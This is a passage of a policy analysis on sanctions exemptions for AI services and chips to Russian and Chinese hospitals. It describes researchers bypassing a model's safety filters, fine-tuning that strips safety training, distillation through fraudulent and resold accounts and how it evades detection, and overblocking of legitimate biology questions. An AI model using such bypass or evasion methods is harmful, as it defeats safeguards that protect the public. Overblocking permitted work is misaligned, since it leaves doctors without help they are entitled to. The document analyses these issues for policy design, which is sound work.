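A licence is valid only in the member state that grants it. If a French AI company served the hospital partly through a German subsidiary, it would have to apply in both countries. Each government sets its own processing times and document requirements, so France could approve the service while Germany was still considering it.

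One licence can cover repeated services. The Commission gives the example of a humanitarian licence for weekly or quarterly services to one Russian customer over a fixed period, with a report at the end to show that the company kept to the conditions. Such a licence would suit an AI subscription. A laboratory could also try to get one before an epidemic began, but would find it harder to show that the service was necessary.

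The Commission says that authorities may not approve a whole sector or activity, citing a 2015 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, in a case brought by a European-Iranian bank, that required them to assess each request individually. Yet Germany's licensing office, BAFA, has issued a "General Approval No. 42" for services under Article 5n, according to the tax news site VATupdate. The approval may be limited to certain customers, such as the Russian subsidiaries of Western companies, but it suggests that providers in Germany could face different paperwork from those in France.

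Member states have to tell each other and the Commission about every licence within two weeks of granting it, so the Commission should know how many humanitarian licences for AI services they have granted. They do not have to report refusals, and Article 5n does not require anyone to publish the figures. A count of approvals alone would not show how many hospitals had asked or how many providers had decided not to apply.

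Even a licensed service may be hard to pay for. By July 2026 the EU had banned transactions with more than 100 Russian banks. Payments necessary for humanitarian purposes are exempt, but the exemption does not lift a separate ban on providing those banks with financial messaging, which banks use to send each other payment instructions. A hospital's bank could therefore be unable to send a lawful payment. The 22nd package, which the Commission proposed in November, would remove about 60 Russian banks from SWIFT, the main international messaging system.

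### The American exception for medical devices

By contrast, in 2024 the US Commerce Department created a standing permission to send unlisted medical devices and their parts to Russia and Belarus. It comes with light checks, such as a signed statement from the recipient.

An American company could probably use this permission to sell a Russian hospital an installed program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, if the program counted as an unlisted medical device. The permission would not cover a general-purpose AI assistant or a server full of controlled AI chips. Under the European system, authorities can license a much wider range of AI services, including a general assistant or rented computing, but each applicant needs its own license.

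The American method suits a program that does one job, because a false statement by the buyer would do little harm. It would be too weak for rented AI chips, where a false statement could do much more harm and an official has good reason to check the customer first. The EU requires an individual licence for rented chips. It also requires one for a diagnostic program that stays on its maker's server, which seems an unnecessary burden. The Commission acknowledges that American and British law allow general licences, but says that in the EU such a broad permission would amount to an exemption, which only the Council can create.

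### What the ban achieves when the leading providers are not European

A European licence would not give the hospital access to the leading American models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not serve Russia. The hospital would need a European company that had a suitable model and wanted the business.

The ban on hosted models therefore probably takes away little that Russia could otherwise have had, though the recitals do not estimate how much Russian organisations were spending on European AI services. The ban does stop European companies from filling the gap left by American ones, and it closes some indirect routes. For example, a company in Cyprus is not allowed to buy access to an American model and resell it to a Russian arms manufacturer. According to the Commission, EU sanctions typically apply to companies doing business in the EU as well as to European ones, so an American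 company that served Russian organisations from a data centre in Ireland could also be breaking the law.

The ban on high-performance computing will probably matter more. Europe has many data centres with advanced chips, whoever designed them, and without the ban a Russian company could get around the export restrictions on electronics by renting chips there. The Commission says the aim is to block access to the EU's large-scale computing power. A hospital that only wants to ask a model questions does not need to rent chips.

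EU law does not bind Chinese companies working from China, and Russians can download capable Chinese models for free. A weapons laboratory will usually have the engineers and computers to run such a model, while a provincial hospital may have neither and would gain more from a hosted service. The ban on hosted models could therefore inconvenience the hospital more than the laboratory, though few Russian hospitals are likely to have used European AI before the ban.

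## China: exemptions in the American chip controls

Unlike the European ban on AI services to Russia, the American controls on AI chips for China do not list humanitarian purposes among the grounds for a licence. The controls have at various times exempted small orders, American-owned companies and software that recommends videos, but officials have mentioned hospitals only as an example of a harmless small buyer. A Chinese hospital that wants restricted chips therefore has to qualify for an exemption written for other buyers, or find a supplier willing to apply for a specific licence.

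### The small-order allowance of January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world and set quotas for most countries. The rule also created three standing permissions, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). One let a buyer receive the equivalent of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the country's quota. According to a White House fact sheet, most orders were below the limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations "for clearly innocuous purposes".

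The limit was 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in American chip rules. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Few hospitals need 1,700 such chips, which would fill more than 200 servers. The allowance was for small buyers of every kind, and hospitals would have benefited because they are small.

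No hospital in China could have used the allowance, because the rule excluded buyers with headquarters in Macau or in any country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, Somalia and South Sudan, so an exclusion meant for strategic rivals also shut out hospitals in countries with no prospect of building a frontier model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nobody needed the allowance, so there is no record of whether small buyers would have pooled their chips or passed them on.

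### Buying chips with a licence

A year later the United States made it somewhat easier to sell chips to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The best known is Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. A hospital's supplier would previously have had to persuade officials to make an exception. Officials can now weigh the hospital's purpose on its merits, though they don't have to approve the sale.

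The conditions suit large orders. For example, an exporter has to certify that American customers have enough supply, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. Nvidia can spread that work over a sale of 50,000 chips to an internet company. A distributor selling one server to a cancer hospital has much less reason to do it, just as makers of medical equipment had little reason to learn the Cuban licensing procedure. The Chinese government might also stop the shipment, because it has discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips.

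In March 2026 press reports described a draft rule that would have revived the idea of a small-order tier, with a simpler review for orders of up to about 1,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Each of those chips does at least twice the work of an H100, so the tier would have covered more computing power than the 2025 allowance. But it was part of a plan for sales to the rest of the world and would not have opened the Chinese market. A simpler review would help a hospital only if it had a deadline, as the review for American chicken sold to Cuba does.

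### Renting chips in another country

For years, renting chips was easier. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that cloud computing was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

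The remote computing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed this route. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. BIS will decide applications case by case.

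"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's faster B200s. A hospital that rents eight chips to analyse scans, or even 80 to develop its own diagnostic models, is far below the threshold. It doesn't have to prove that its purpose is medical or let anyone inspect its work, though other bans, such as those on military users, still apply. Although the November rule tightens the controls, its threshold is more useful to a Chinese hospital than any of the earlier exemptions.

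It is not entirely clear whose computing counts towards the threshold, so it may be less generous in practice. BIS describes the new control as covering computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster treat the 12 million as a total for a data centre, or for several "linked" ones that share work over a network. If all Chinese customers count together, a hospital renting 50 chips could push a data centre over the limit when a Chinese manufacturer already rents 720 there.

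On that reading, a large cloud company would have difficulty supplying the hospital, because its data centres are usually linked and it probably has enough Chinese customers to be over the limit already. It could apply for a licence, keep its Chinese customers on separate machines, or stop serving them. A small cloud company with no other Chinese customers could serve the hospital without a licence, but it is less likely to have a lawyer who can confirm this.

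Operators have reason to be cautious. Under American export rules, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable, so an operator cannot protect itself by not asking who owns a customer. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business was delayed or cancelled in roughly the first two weeks after the rule came out. Much of that was presumably the large-scale renting that the rule was meant to stop. It is not yet known whether any small customers also lost access.

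The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send new chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files the required reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Shanghai hospital that wants to rent up-to-date chips in a Singapore data centre will therefore probably need to use a company with American headquarters.

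### Why recommender systems are exempt

The November rule has one exemption based on how a customer uses the chips. Chinese companies may rent any amount of computing for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. BIS says it exempted these functions because they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses of advanced chips.

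A program that looks for tumours in mammograms doesn't pose the same threat either. BIS has accepted that a use can be harmless enough to exempt even when the customer is a large Chinese company and the chips are ones it could not freely buy. Yet the rule's summary mentions no exemption for health care or research. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This makes the omission more striking, because the Treasury's sanctions office has for years given standing permissions for medicine.

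The commercial interests differ too. Recommender systems bring in much of the income of online retailers and social media companies, which rent huge amounts of computing. A hospital that rents eight chips is a minor customer for a data centre. The threshold already exempts that hospital, so a medical exemption would mainly help a company that wanted to run one service for thousands of hospitals. Such a company could ask for an exemption in the public comments on the rule, which are open until 19 January 2027.

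The recommender exemption is hard to verify. BIS requires data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect owners. Ownership checks can identify a customer as ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, but they don't show whether it is using the computing power to recommend videos or to develop large language models, and ByteDance does both. The summary gives examples of exempt users, such as online retailers, but no technical test for distinguishing recommenders from other systems.

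An operator who saw only the load on the chips might not be able to tell whether a customer was training a recommender or a language model. A traditional recommender spends much of its time looking up entries in enormous tables of users and products, whereas a language model mostly does dense arithmetic. But the two are becoming more alike. In 2024 engineers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters that predicts a user's next action in much the way a language model predicts the next word.

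### How many chips would medicine need?

One way to set the limit for an exemption based on quantity is to estimate how many chips it would take to serve every patient in China, and then consider what else those chips could do.

China has roughly 10 billion medical visits a year. If an AI model helped with every visit and processed 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each time, enough for several pages of notes, questions and answers, it would process 10<sup>14</sup> tokens a year. Each parameter the model uses takes about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. If the model used 100 billion of its parameters for each token, a token would take 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations and a year of visits would take 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

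An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI models. When it is answering questions, it is idle much of the time while data arrives from memory, so this estimate assumes it achieves 20% of that speed. At that rate, it would do about 6.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in a year, and the service would need about 3,200 chips. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, they would cost $120 million.

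The same chips would run more efficiently if the government used them to train a model instead. At 40% of full speed for 90 days, 3,200 chips would perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The medical chips would need about two and a half years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but some of those models may have needed far fewer. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent progress, so the model that 10<sup>25</sup> operations can train will probably improve each year.

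These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one or two at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | H100s needed for the service | Operations if the same chips train a model for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,200 | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Doctors use the model for one visit in ten | 320 | 1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| The model uses 20 billion parameters per token | 640 | 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
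| Demand at the busiest time is three times the average | 9,600 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Each visit takes 50,000 tokens | 16,000 | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Each visit takes 50,000 tokens, and demand peaks at three times the average | 48,000 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The highest estimate is 150 times the lowest, and none of the assumptions is absurd. Doctors would not use the model for every repeat prescription, which favours the low estimates. But a model that reads scans or reasons at length before answering could easily process 50,000 tokens per visit. At the top of the range, an honest health ministry might request enough chips to train a frontier model. So officials could not set a safe limit based only on how much computing medicine needs.

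Peak demand also creates a problem, because patients mostly see doctors during the day and a service with 9,600 chips would leave most of them idle at night. If somebody used them to train a model for 12 hours a night at 40% of full speed, they would perform about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 nights without delaying answers to patients. An inspector who visited during the day would find every chip doing medical work. Renting avoids this problem because the data centre can rent the chips to other customers at night.

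Chips also have military uses besides training. On the first set of assumptions, 3,200 chips process about 3 million tokens a second, enough for some 60,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second each. An intelligence service could use that capacity to run a model it had downloaded for free, and limits designed to prevent training would not stop it.

However, 3,200 chips is a small number compared with the computing power China already has. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million H100s. If the estimate is roughly right, the whole medical service would add about 0.3% to that total. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2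 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to The News International's *China's tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026). It now expects to give priority to Chinese chips. The medical service would cost less than 3% of what Tencent had planned to spend.

This makes leakage from a small exemption less worrying, but it also weakens the case for having one. A country with a million advanced chips can assign 3,200 to its hospitals. If it would do so without an exemption, the exemption would free 3,200 chips for other work.

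### Exempting small quantities

The best argument for a quantity limit is that officials only have to count chips. A hospital knows in advance whether it qualifies, and its supplier doesn't have to judge whether a research project is medical. The limit also roughly matches the danger from training, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips running for months. A customer who rented 760 H100s, the most that the November rule allows without a licence, would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

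The exemption for small orders is weak because the orders add up. The 2025 allowance limited each buyer to 1,700 chips per calendar year, so one buyer could have received 1,700 in December and another 1,700 in January. Twenty buyers working together could have acquired 34,000 chips in a year, enough to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. They would have had to bring the chips together in one place and connect them with a fast network, a large construction project that is hard to hide from satellites. But a government could easily do this inside its own territory, where American officials have trouble visiting even one building.

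Splitting is even easier with rented chips, because nobody has to move them. A Chinese company could rent 760 H100s from each of 43 unlinked data centres, for a total of about 32,700. Training one model across so many sites would be slow, and BIS might treat the sites as linked if they shared the work over a network. But each site could run copies of a finished model without any link to the others. Even 760 chips could support about 15,000 conversations at once, which would be plenty for a military laboratory that wanted help writing hacking software.

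The obvious remedy, counting all buyers with the same owner as one, works for private companies, but most Chinese patients go to public hospitals, which the state ultimately owns. If the public hospitals counted as a single buyer, they would have to share an allowance of 1,700 chips, about half of what the national service needs on the first set of assumptions. China's roughly 38,000 hospitals could instead order one server each if they were counted separately, and would receive about 300,000 chips in total. A national ceiling on all medical orders would avoid both the shortage and the excess, but the Chinese government would probably then decide which hospitals got the chips.

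### Exempting hospitals and drug companies

An exemption for particular kinds of buyer, such as hospitals, would direct the benefit to patients instead of to every small company. Suppliers could also check whether a buyer qualifies, because a hospital has a licence to treat patients, a building and a public reputation, while a company that exists only to resell chips may have none of these. BIS already exempts one kind of buyer, American-owned companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

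But a genuine medical company can still pass chips on. In October 2024 Bloomberg, citing trade records, reported that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company based in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year. The servers, worth about $300 million, were a model that holds eight AI chips, mostly Nvidia H100s. No medical exemption was involved. American rules allowed the chips to go to India without a licence but required one for sending them on to Russia.

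Shreya made and sold medicines, so an official who checked only whether it was a real drug company would have approved it. The quantity should have raised more doubts, because the servers could have held almost 9,000 chips, nearly three times the 3,200 needed to help with every medical visit in China. A drug company might use a few dozen to search for new molecules. An exemption that restricted both the type of buyer and the number of chips, to say 64, would have covered any plausible medical need Shreya had but less than 1% of what it reportedly shipped.

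An end-use check would probably also have revealed the problem, because Shreya could not have shown the servers to an inspector who visited Mumbai. But an inspector can visit Mumbai much more easily than Shanghai.

The type of buyer is also a poor guide to military links in China. The People's Liberation Army runs large hospitals that treat many civilians. Exempting these hospitals would supply chips to part of the army, but excluding them would deny cancer patients the benefits because of who owns their hospital. Universities raise the same difficulty, since one university may have both a teaching hospital and a defence laboratory. Officials could exempt only the hospitals they name, which is safer but amounts to giving each a specific licence.

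A small medical exemption would probably not be the easiest route for diverting chips on a large scale, provided that officials checked the quantities ordered. A company that runs data centres can order thousands of chips without looking odd, whereas a hospital that did so would attract attention. Stan reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips.

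### Exempting medical use

An exemption based on use comes closest to the moral reason for having one, because it would cover a cancer patient's care even in a military hospital and would not cover a weapons project just because it was in a civilian one. The recommender exemption shows that BIS is willing to write such a rule. BIS could also exempt systems that read medical images, for example, without exempting general-purpose models.

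Humanitarian exemptions are difficult to apply because a chip seller knows how the chips will be used only from what the buyer says. A company that rents out chips in a data centre can learn more, but neither its staff nor a monitor built into the chips could easily distinguish medical from military work without reading patients' records.

The value of lying also depends on how many chips an exempt user may have. Someone who falsely claims to run a recommender system can rent an unlimited number. Someone who falsely claims to be reading mammograms on eight chips would gain very little, because a customer can already rent eight chips for other uses without lying. A medical-use exemption therefore matters, and becomes dangerous, only above the 760-chip threshold. An applicant that needed so many chips would be a national service or a large research institute, which could afford a specific licence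 and the inspections that came with it.

When chips leave the seller's control, even a truthful statement of use holds only for a limited time. A hospital that buys a server for radiology in 2027 may replace it in 2031 and sell the old one to the highest bidder without telling BIS. If the hospital rents chips instead, the data centre keeps them and assigns them to another customer when the contract ends.

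## Hosted models: opening a medical service to a rival's hospitals

A government risks less by letting a rival's hospitals use a hosted model than by selling them chips, because the provider can cut off access at any time. This also makes a hosted model riskier for the hospitals to rely on. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers three days after releasing them.

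### The order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different filters. Fable was for the general public, and its filters blocked help with hacking and with most of biology. Mythos had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through its Project Glasswing programme.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable's filters and get the model to identify software flaws. On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order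 a misunderstanding and said that other public models could find the same flaws.

Commerce gave the order in a private letter. It often uses such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Commerce had also never before treated access to a model as an export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the government will probably argue that distillation makes access to a model equivalent to receiving its technology. The essay casts doubt on this argument because the rules let a company give a foreigner in the United States a finished program, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

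On 26 June Commerce sent a second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. Anthropic restored Fable the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but Mythos came back only for a set of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

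### An exemption by secret list

Commerce did not publish the annex. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) puts the number of approved companies and institutions at more than 100, but GovCon Wire reports that the department did not give a number. Nobody outside seems to know whether a health organisation was among them, but it is quite possible, because many of the approved companies belonged to Glasswing, according to Hiru News. Ten days before the order, Anthropic had offered an earlier version of Mythos to 150 more organisations in 15 countries. Some were in health care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but Anthropic would not name them. A hospital group on the list would have used Mythos to find flaws in its software before hackers did, which protects patients but is largely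 unrelated to their treatment.

No hospital or doctor seems to have publicly reported harm from the shutdown. Fable had been available for only three days, so nobody had come to depend on it. Doctors also lost less than other users, because Fable's filters already passed most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Anthropic launched a workbench for scientists at about the time it restored Fable, and that also ran on older models, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026). The June shutdown would have been much worse for a hospital that had spent two years building a service into its cancer clinics.

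Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of millions of individual users, but it could identify the 100 organisations on the named list, and the letter automatically covered their foreign employees. A licence that named a Shanghai hospital could cover its doctors in the same way.

In other respects the list was a poor model for a humanitarian exemption. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, complained that no one knew how the government had picked the companies. An organisation left off the list could not tell what it would have to change to get on. Lutnick also reserved the right to alter the list "at any time", so the organisations on it could not plan far ahead. Even the UN committee for North Korea publishes its approvals, so a supplier can see what it may send.

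### A service for 100 hospitals

Suppose the US government let one American provider serve 100 Chinese hospitals with 500 doctors each. After June, the provider would probably want the Commerce Department's written agreement even if the law did not require a licence. No AI company is known to run such a service, but American AI labs already use most of the necessary controls with other customers.

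The provider would first have to know who was using its model. OpenAI runs a specialised model for biologists, and OpenAI's *Request access* sets out how organisations qualify. Each must name a person accountable for safety, give accounts only to staff with an approved need, and close those accounts promptly when the need ends. Whoever submits the request must pass a government ID check. A hospital could meet the same conditions and let its doctors log in only from its own network. But these checks establish only who received an account. Someone else could still use it, and the provider has no staff in Shanghai to check in person.

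A filter would then limit the service to patient care. It would refuse requests to write software, design a machine or plan a laboratory experiment. This should be easier than filtering a public model, which has to answer questions on all but a few dangerous subjects, because the medical service could refuse almost anything unrelated to medicine. In unclear cases, the filter could pass the question to a weaker model, as Anthropic's filters do, so that the doctor still got an answer.

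Hospitals should not be able to train the hosted model on their own data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which as few as ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. The method worked on hosted models whose providers let customers fine-tune them. Hospitals that wanted a model adapted to their own scanners would have to ask the provider to do it or go without.

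Each doctor would also have a daily limit. If the average doctor asked ten questions a day, a limit of 30 would rarely interrupt anyone's work.

Logging is harder because the questions contain patients' records. Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, since some attacks show up only across many requests, and promised to record every time an employee looked at the data. A Chinese hospital that accepted these terms would leave its patients' histories on an American company's computers for a month. In September Anthropic offered large customers an alternative, described in its *Made with Fable 5.1*. The customer keeps the logs in its own cloud storage, automated checks still look for misuse, and by default the customer's own staff do any human review.

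That works for an American bank, whose interests roughly match the provider's, but a rival's hospital would be checking its own records for its own suspected misuse. It would be better for the hospital to remove names and hold the logs, and for doctors from a third country that both governments accept to read a random sample. Reading 500 conversations a month at five minutes each would take about 42 hours, roughly a week's work for one person. The IBM employee who checked China's weather computers saw only the names and running times of programs, whereas these doctors would see the questions and could recognise one that no clinician would ask.

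The provider would still carry most of the responsibility. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that controls on use turn companies into gatekeepers, who must judge customers' intentions even though the companies' commercial interests may differ from the public's. A provider that earned little from 100 hospitals and feared a scandal would tend to cut off any hospital that seemed unusual.

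### Could an AI company train on the answers?

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each roughly one question and its answer. The table shows how long the hospitals in the example would take to produce as many exchanges if each doctor asked ten questions per working day.

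| Company | Exchanges reported | One hospital | 100 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | 30 working days | about a third of a day |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | 680 working days | 7 working days |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | 2,600 working days | 26 working days |

The 100 hospitals would receive about 125 million answers a year, nearly eight times the 16 million that all three companies reportedly collected. If doctors used the service once at each of China's 10 billion medical visits a year, they would receive 16 million answers in about 14 hours. There is no good evidence on how often doctors would use the service, but even at a fifth of the assumed rate, the 100 hospitals would receive about 25 million answers a year.

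The content of the answers matters more than their number. According to Anthropic, the three companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at writing code, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade other answers, which is useful for training. A service that answers only clinical questions would reveal little of these skills. A company that obtained all 125 million honest answers could probably train a better medical model, which would have commercial value and also help treat patients. The answers might also improve the company's general models, since diagnosis involves reasoning, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

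A distiller would therefore gain more by sending its own questions through hospital accounts. Daily limits would not stop a distiller that controlled enough accounts. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 670 exchanges each, and an honest doctor asking ten questions each working day would pass that number in 14 weeks.

The usual warning signs wouldn't help much either. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts on one narrow subject, and it noticed DeepSeek's accounts partly because they shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. A hospital network would do all of this innocently, since its software would attach the same instructions to every chest scan, the health ministry might pay every bill, and requests would surge when the clinics opened. The provider would have to learn what normal hospital traffic looks like before it could spot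 anything unusual.

The third-country doctors would have a better chance of catching a distiller. If it hid 150,000 questions among the year's 125 million, about one question in 830 would be false. A monthly sample of 500 would have a 45% chance of including at least one, and over a year the chance would exceed 99%. This assumes that the doctors would recognise a false question. A distiller could make that difficult by disguising its questions as medical ones, but it would then mostly collect answers about medicine.

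The provider could also make the answers less valuable to distillers by running the hospital service on its previous model. Distillers evidently want the newest one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Hiding the model's reasoning would also help. Fable 5.1, released in September, stopped new accounts on Anthropic's developer service from using a known trick to extract that reasoning. But a doctor who sees only "probably sarcoidosis" can't check how the model reached that diagnosis, so a safe medical service needs to give some reasons.

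The leakage a hospital service would add also depends on what distillers can get elsewhere. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematic distillation, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). As reported in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that the companies had drawn billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They said Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5. They also said Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. If so, a promise from China's health ministry not to distil the medical service would not by itself restrain the companies most likely to do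 it.

China's embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations, according to TechRadar, and said Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property. The agencies and Anthropic also have an interest in making the problem look large. But even if they exaggerate, a Chinese AI company can apparently reach American models without using a hospital's access. Hospital access would become more tempting if providers closed the other routes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects detection to improve and doubts that distilled models' abilities will last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

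### Shared and resold accounts

A doctor might lend her login to a cousin who works at a software company, or a hospital manager might sell a few hundred logins to a broker. Brokers already resell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic, one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from its ordinary customers, which made both harder to detect.

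Anthropic also reported that fraudsters most often exploited accounts for education, security research and start-ups. All three kinds of account offer favourable terms to a deserving group, as a medical exemption would. Faking a hospital is harder than faking a start-up, but a dishonest administrator at a real hospital could still abuse the exemption.

Price and usefulness determine how tempting resale would be. Fable costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. A medical question that used 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output would cost seven cents, so a doctor who asked ten each working day would use about $175 worth a year. The accounts might sell for more than that in a country where Anthropic sells nothing, but few people would pay much for a chatbot that refuses to write code and stops after 30 questions. The topic filter and the daily limit would therefore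 deter resale more than another identity check would. These restrictions wouldn't stop an army doctor from borrowing a colleague's account to treat a soldier, but most people would tolerate that.

A legitimate service might even weaken the brokers. Chinese doctors can now get an American model only through them, and each doctor who does adds a little to the traffic that hides distillers. Gomes argues more broadly that bans without a supervised alternative push users towards channels nobody monitors, citing a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that employees evade bans, but it doesn't show how many hospital users would switch to a supervised service with narrower answers.

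### Medicine and dangerous biology

Distillation takes many thousands of answers, but a few good ones might help someone who wanted to make a biological weapon. Random audits are almost useless against such rare questions, so the filter has to catch them when someone asks them. If one question in a million were dangerous, an auditor who read 500 randomly chosen conversations a month would need more than a century to have an even chance of seeing one.

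The danger has grown as models have improved. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions connected with biological weapons. In June 2026 it said it was no longer sure this was enough, because models could now complete real scientific tasks and well-resourced groups might want their help. Its newest models did better than specialised software on one step in designing gene therapies, and Anthropic warned that the same skill could be misused. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the company's specialised biology model, given ten attempts, beat 95% of human experts' scores on a prediction task. Such tests measure skill at parts of a job but don't show that a user could carry out the whole of it, which also takes materials, equipment and practice. For more direct evidence, Anthropic has run controlled trials in which some people planned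 a hypothetical attack with the internet alone and others also had a model without safeguards.

Some medical work that matters to patients draws on this knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the germ the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can describe such work in the same words as a medical researcher.

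Anthropic responded by launching Fable with almost all biology blocked, which drew a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. In August Anthropic retrained the filter, which then passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model in the company's tests. Fable now helps with test results, symptoms and many clinical tasks. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecule design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic says professional biologists and drug developers therefore cannot yet rely on Fable.

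The 85% figure is a reduction, not an error rate. Anthropic has said that all its filters together intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions at launch, but most of those sessions had nothing to do with medicine. Neither figure measures how often the filter stops a doctor with a legitimate question. That rate probably varies widely between specialties, since an infectious-disease doctor asks about dangerous germs every day and an orthopaedic surgeon seldom does.

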